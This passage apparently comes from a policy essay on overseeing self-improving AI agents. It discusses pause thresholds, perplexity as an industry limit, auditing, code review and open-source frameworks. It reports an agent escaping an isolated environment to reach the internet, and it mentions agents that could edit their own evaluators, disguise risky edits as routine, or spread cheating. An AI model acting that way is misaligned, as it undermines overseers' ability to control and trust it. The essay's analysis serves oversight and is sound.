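| OpenAI, "High" | The model is as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
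| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | A fuller argument about the risks in its published risk reports | Company leaders, with outside review in some cases |
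| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a review of the safety case, including before large internal deployments | Internal committees |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stricter security and the same review | Internal committees |

A threshold based on the pace of research covers gains from any source, including a scaffold. It is much harder to measure than compute, because the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. The thresholds also differ between companies, so research that became three times as fast would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is fivefold. OpenAI might also confirm that its threshold had been met only after much of the progress had happened. If research ran at five times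 the 2024 pace for three months before OpenAI was sure, the company would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's February revision removed its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. According to Mint, it has since said it would slow or temporarily pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same. OpenAI's framework lets it relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

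### The dispute over pace

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that AI companies accept independent evaluators working inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to accepting the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Yet Mint reports that Musk had said in March that each Grok model was built by the one before it, and that his company could fully automate the process by the end of 2027.

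OpenAI had already paused some work by then. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company stopped some reinforcement-learning runs after the Hugging Face incident while it strengthened its security, testing and monitoring. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* describes a second pause in September, after an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. These pauses show a company can stop valuable work at short notice. But OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to restart, and both pauses came only after a failure.

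President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's delay of one of its own models over safety concerns. His example is a reasonable argument for deciding case by case, which doesn't hold back a careful company because of another's mistake. That approach works only if each company recognizes its own dangerous models in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

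On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that month, calls for common technical standards, including shared measurements and incident reporting. The standards would also include measures of recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI does not intend the standards as a licensing system or as mandatory approval before release, so a company could fail to meet them and still release its model unless a government intervened.

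The companies' commercial position complicates this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". After the listing, securities rules limited what the company could safely publish until 14 December.

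### Perplexity as a common measure

Any agreement to slow down needs a way to tell how far each company has gone. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training:

```
log-perplexity = -(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + ... + ln p_N) / N
```

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. At a score of 0.70, the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token is e^(−0.70), or about 50%.

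OpenAI published years of its own scores, which Free Press Journal summarizes in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft then tested one of its models on the same text.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.819 | 44% | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
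| About 0.76 | 47% | An OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | The range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone for crossing it is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He expects that AI could help produce a wave of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve. OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing investment, and only partly to automation.

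Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a measure because it reflects improvements in algorithms, which can produce a stronger model with the same compute. This holds whether people or AI systems found the algorithms.

Comparing companies is harder. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total log loss of 200. If one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. The second model would appear to have passed the 0.68 line although it is no better. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which gives both models 200/(1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.29. Companies would also need to use the same test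 text and keep it out of their training data.

Perplexity has a more basic problem for self-rewriting agents, because it measures the underlying model and no change to the scaffold can affect it. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that the metric also misses advances made outside the main training stage, such as step-by-step reasoning. The thezvi newsletter notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all the progress in between.

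Pachocki's proposal refers to perplexity "and other measurements", and limits on agents would have to rely mostly on the other measurements. These could include how much an agent speeds up research, or the best result it achieves on held-out tasks with any scaffold. The plan lacks a first limit and a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. It also doesn't specify what the safety milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

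### Reporting internal use

An agent that improves AI research may matter most before anyone outside the company can use it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore use an agent internally for months to build its next model with few duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The largest models are a partial exception. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the systemic-risk threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

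California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public doesn't automatically see these summaries.

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly disclose progress towards recursive self-improvement, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI has begun to do this itself with *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which covers agent use, how researchers spend their time, the number of experiments and the models' capability scores. These figures help track one company over time, but they could miss a self-rewriting agent that a small team runs on a modest budget. A more specific report would cover whether any agent can change its own code, whether it can change the procedure that selects its successors, and how much it has gained on held-out tests.

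Some details in public reports could help competitors copy a successful method. A regulator could receive the details in confidence and publish only the totals, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to notice a problem.

### Auditing a system that keeps changing

An audit normally applies to a particular version of a system. If an agent ships a new version every week and is audited every 13 weeks, 12 of every 13 versions go unaudited. Auditing all of them would take 13 times as much work and could delay urgent security fixes.

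Auditors can instead examine the process that approves new versions. They would check that the agent can't edit the evaluator or the safety tests, then submit deliberately faulty versions to see whether the process rejects them. Any change to that process, or to the agent's tools, permissions or records, would require a new audit. This resembles the EU's provision for changes determined in advance. Under both approaches, a version can pass every planned test and still be dangerous in a way nobody anticipated.

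Good records make a failure easier to investigate. If an agent has a safeguard that its descendant 64 edits later lacks, an auditor can test the version halfway between them to see which half of the lineage lost the safeguard, then repeat the process on that half. This finds the responsible edit in six tests, provided that the safeguard never returned after it was lost. The search requires stored copies of the intermediate versions.

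Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes could follow changes as they happen. They might notice that staff had stopped investigating alerts, which an annual visit would probably miss. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months can lose some independence, and a contract that lets the company edit their findings would make this worse. They need the right to report a serious problem without the company's permission.

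### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Human approval loses its value when the reviewer has no time to understand the change. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warned in Cybernews that engineers could become "rubber stamps". He suggests measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognize how serious it could be.

If agents propose 400 changes a day and a team can review 100 properly, the backlog grows by 300 a day and reaches 6,000 after 20 working days. The company can slow the agents down, hire more reviewers, approve some changes without reading them, or give part of the review to another AI system.

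Some companies already have a product for the last of these. Linford (2026) reports in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* that Anthropic has released a test version of Claude Ship, which lets agents approve routine code changes. That could free people to examine risky changes, but only if "routine" is strictly defined. Edits to the evaluator, permissions, network access, monitoring or safety instructions should always go to a person. If these made up 5% of the 400 daily changes, the team would have 20 to review and enough time to do it well. The software that sorts the changes must be outside the agents' control, or an agent could get a risky edit approved by making it look routine.

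Automatic review is also weaker if the same model writes and checks the code, since it may miss its own mistakes for the same reason it made them. Linford mentions a study of 20,111 agents in which cheating spread after one accepted example, so a single wrong approval could have wider effects in a system that learns from past approvals. Because of a similar concern about independence, Colorado has adopted a rule that bars an AI system from helping people review the decisions it made.

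### Open-source frameworks

Anyone can download OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve, and some of the runs described earlier cost only a few dollars. Compute thresholds don't affect people who use these frameworks. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, though not models with systemic risk. An evolutionary framework is ordinary code that sends requests to a model, and is not itself a model.

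Open frameworks clearly benefit research. Being able to run and alter the software let Pelleriti and colleagues study 121 evolutionary runs and let Smith find that a simple loop matched more elaborate systems. If only large companies had these systems, outsiders would have to rely much more on the companies' claims. Open code also lets users find and fix weaknesses in an evaluator.

The main objection to publishing a framework is that nobody can recall it if it turns out to help people build harmful agents, and users can delete any safeguard it contains. But restricting frameworks would be difficult, because the basic search loop takes about a dozen lines of code and a competent programmer with access to a strong language model could rebuild it.

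Controls are better placed on access to the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for dangerous activity and close accounts, although it may see only scattered requests if a search uses several providers. It loses this control once people can download the weights, so the decision to publish them is the last reliable point of control. Testing before that decision should include the best scaffolds available, because testing only a plain chatbot could badly underestimate what the model can do after someone spends two weeks evolving the code around it.
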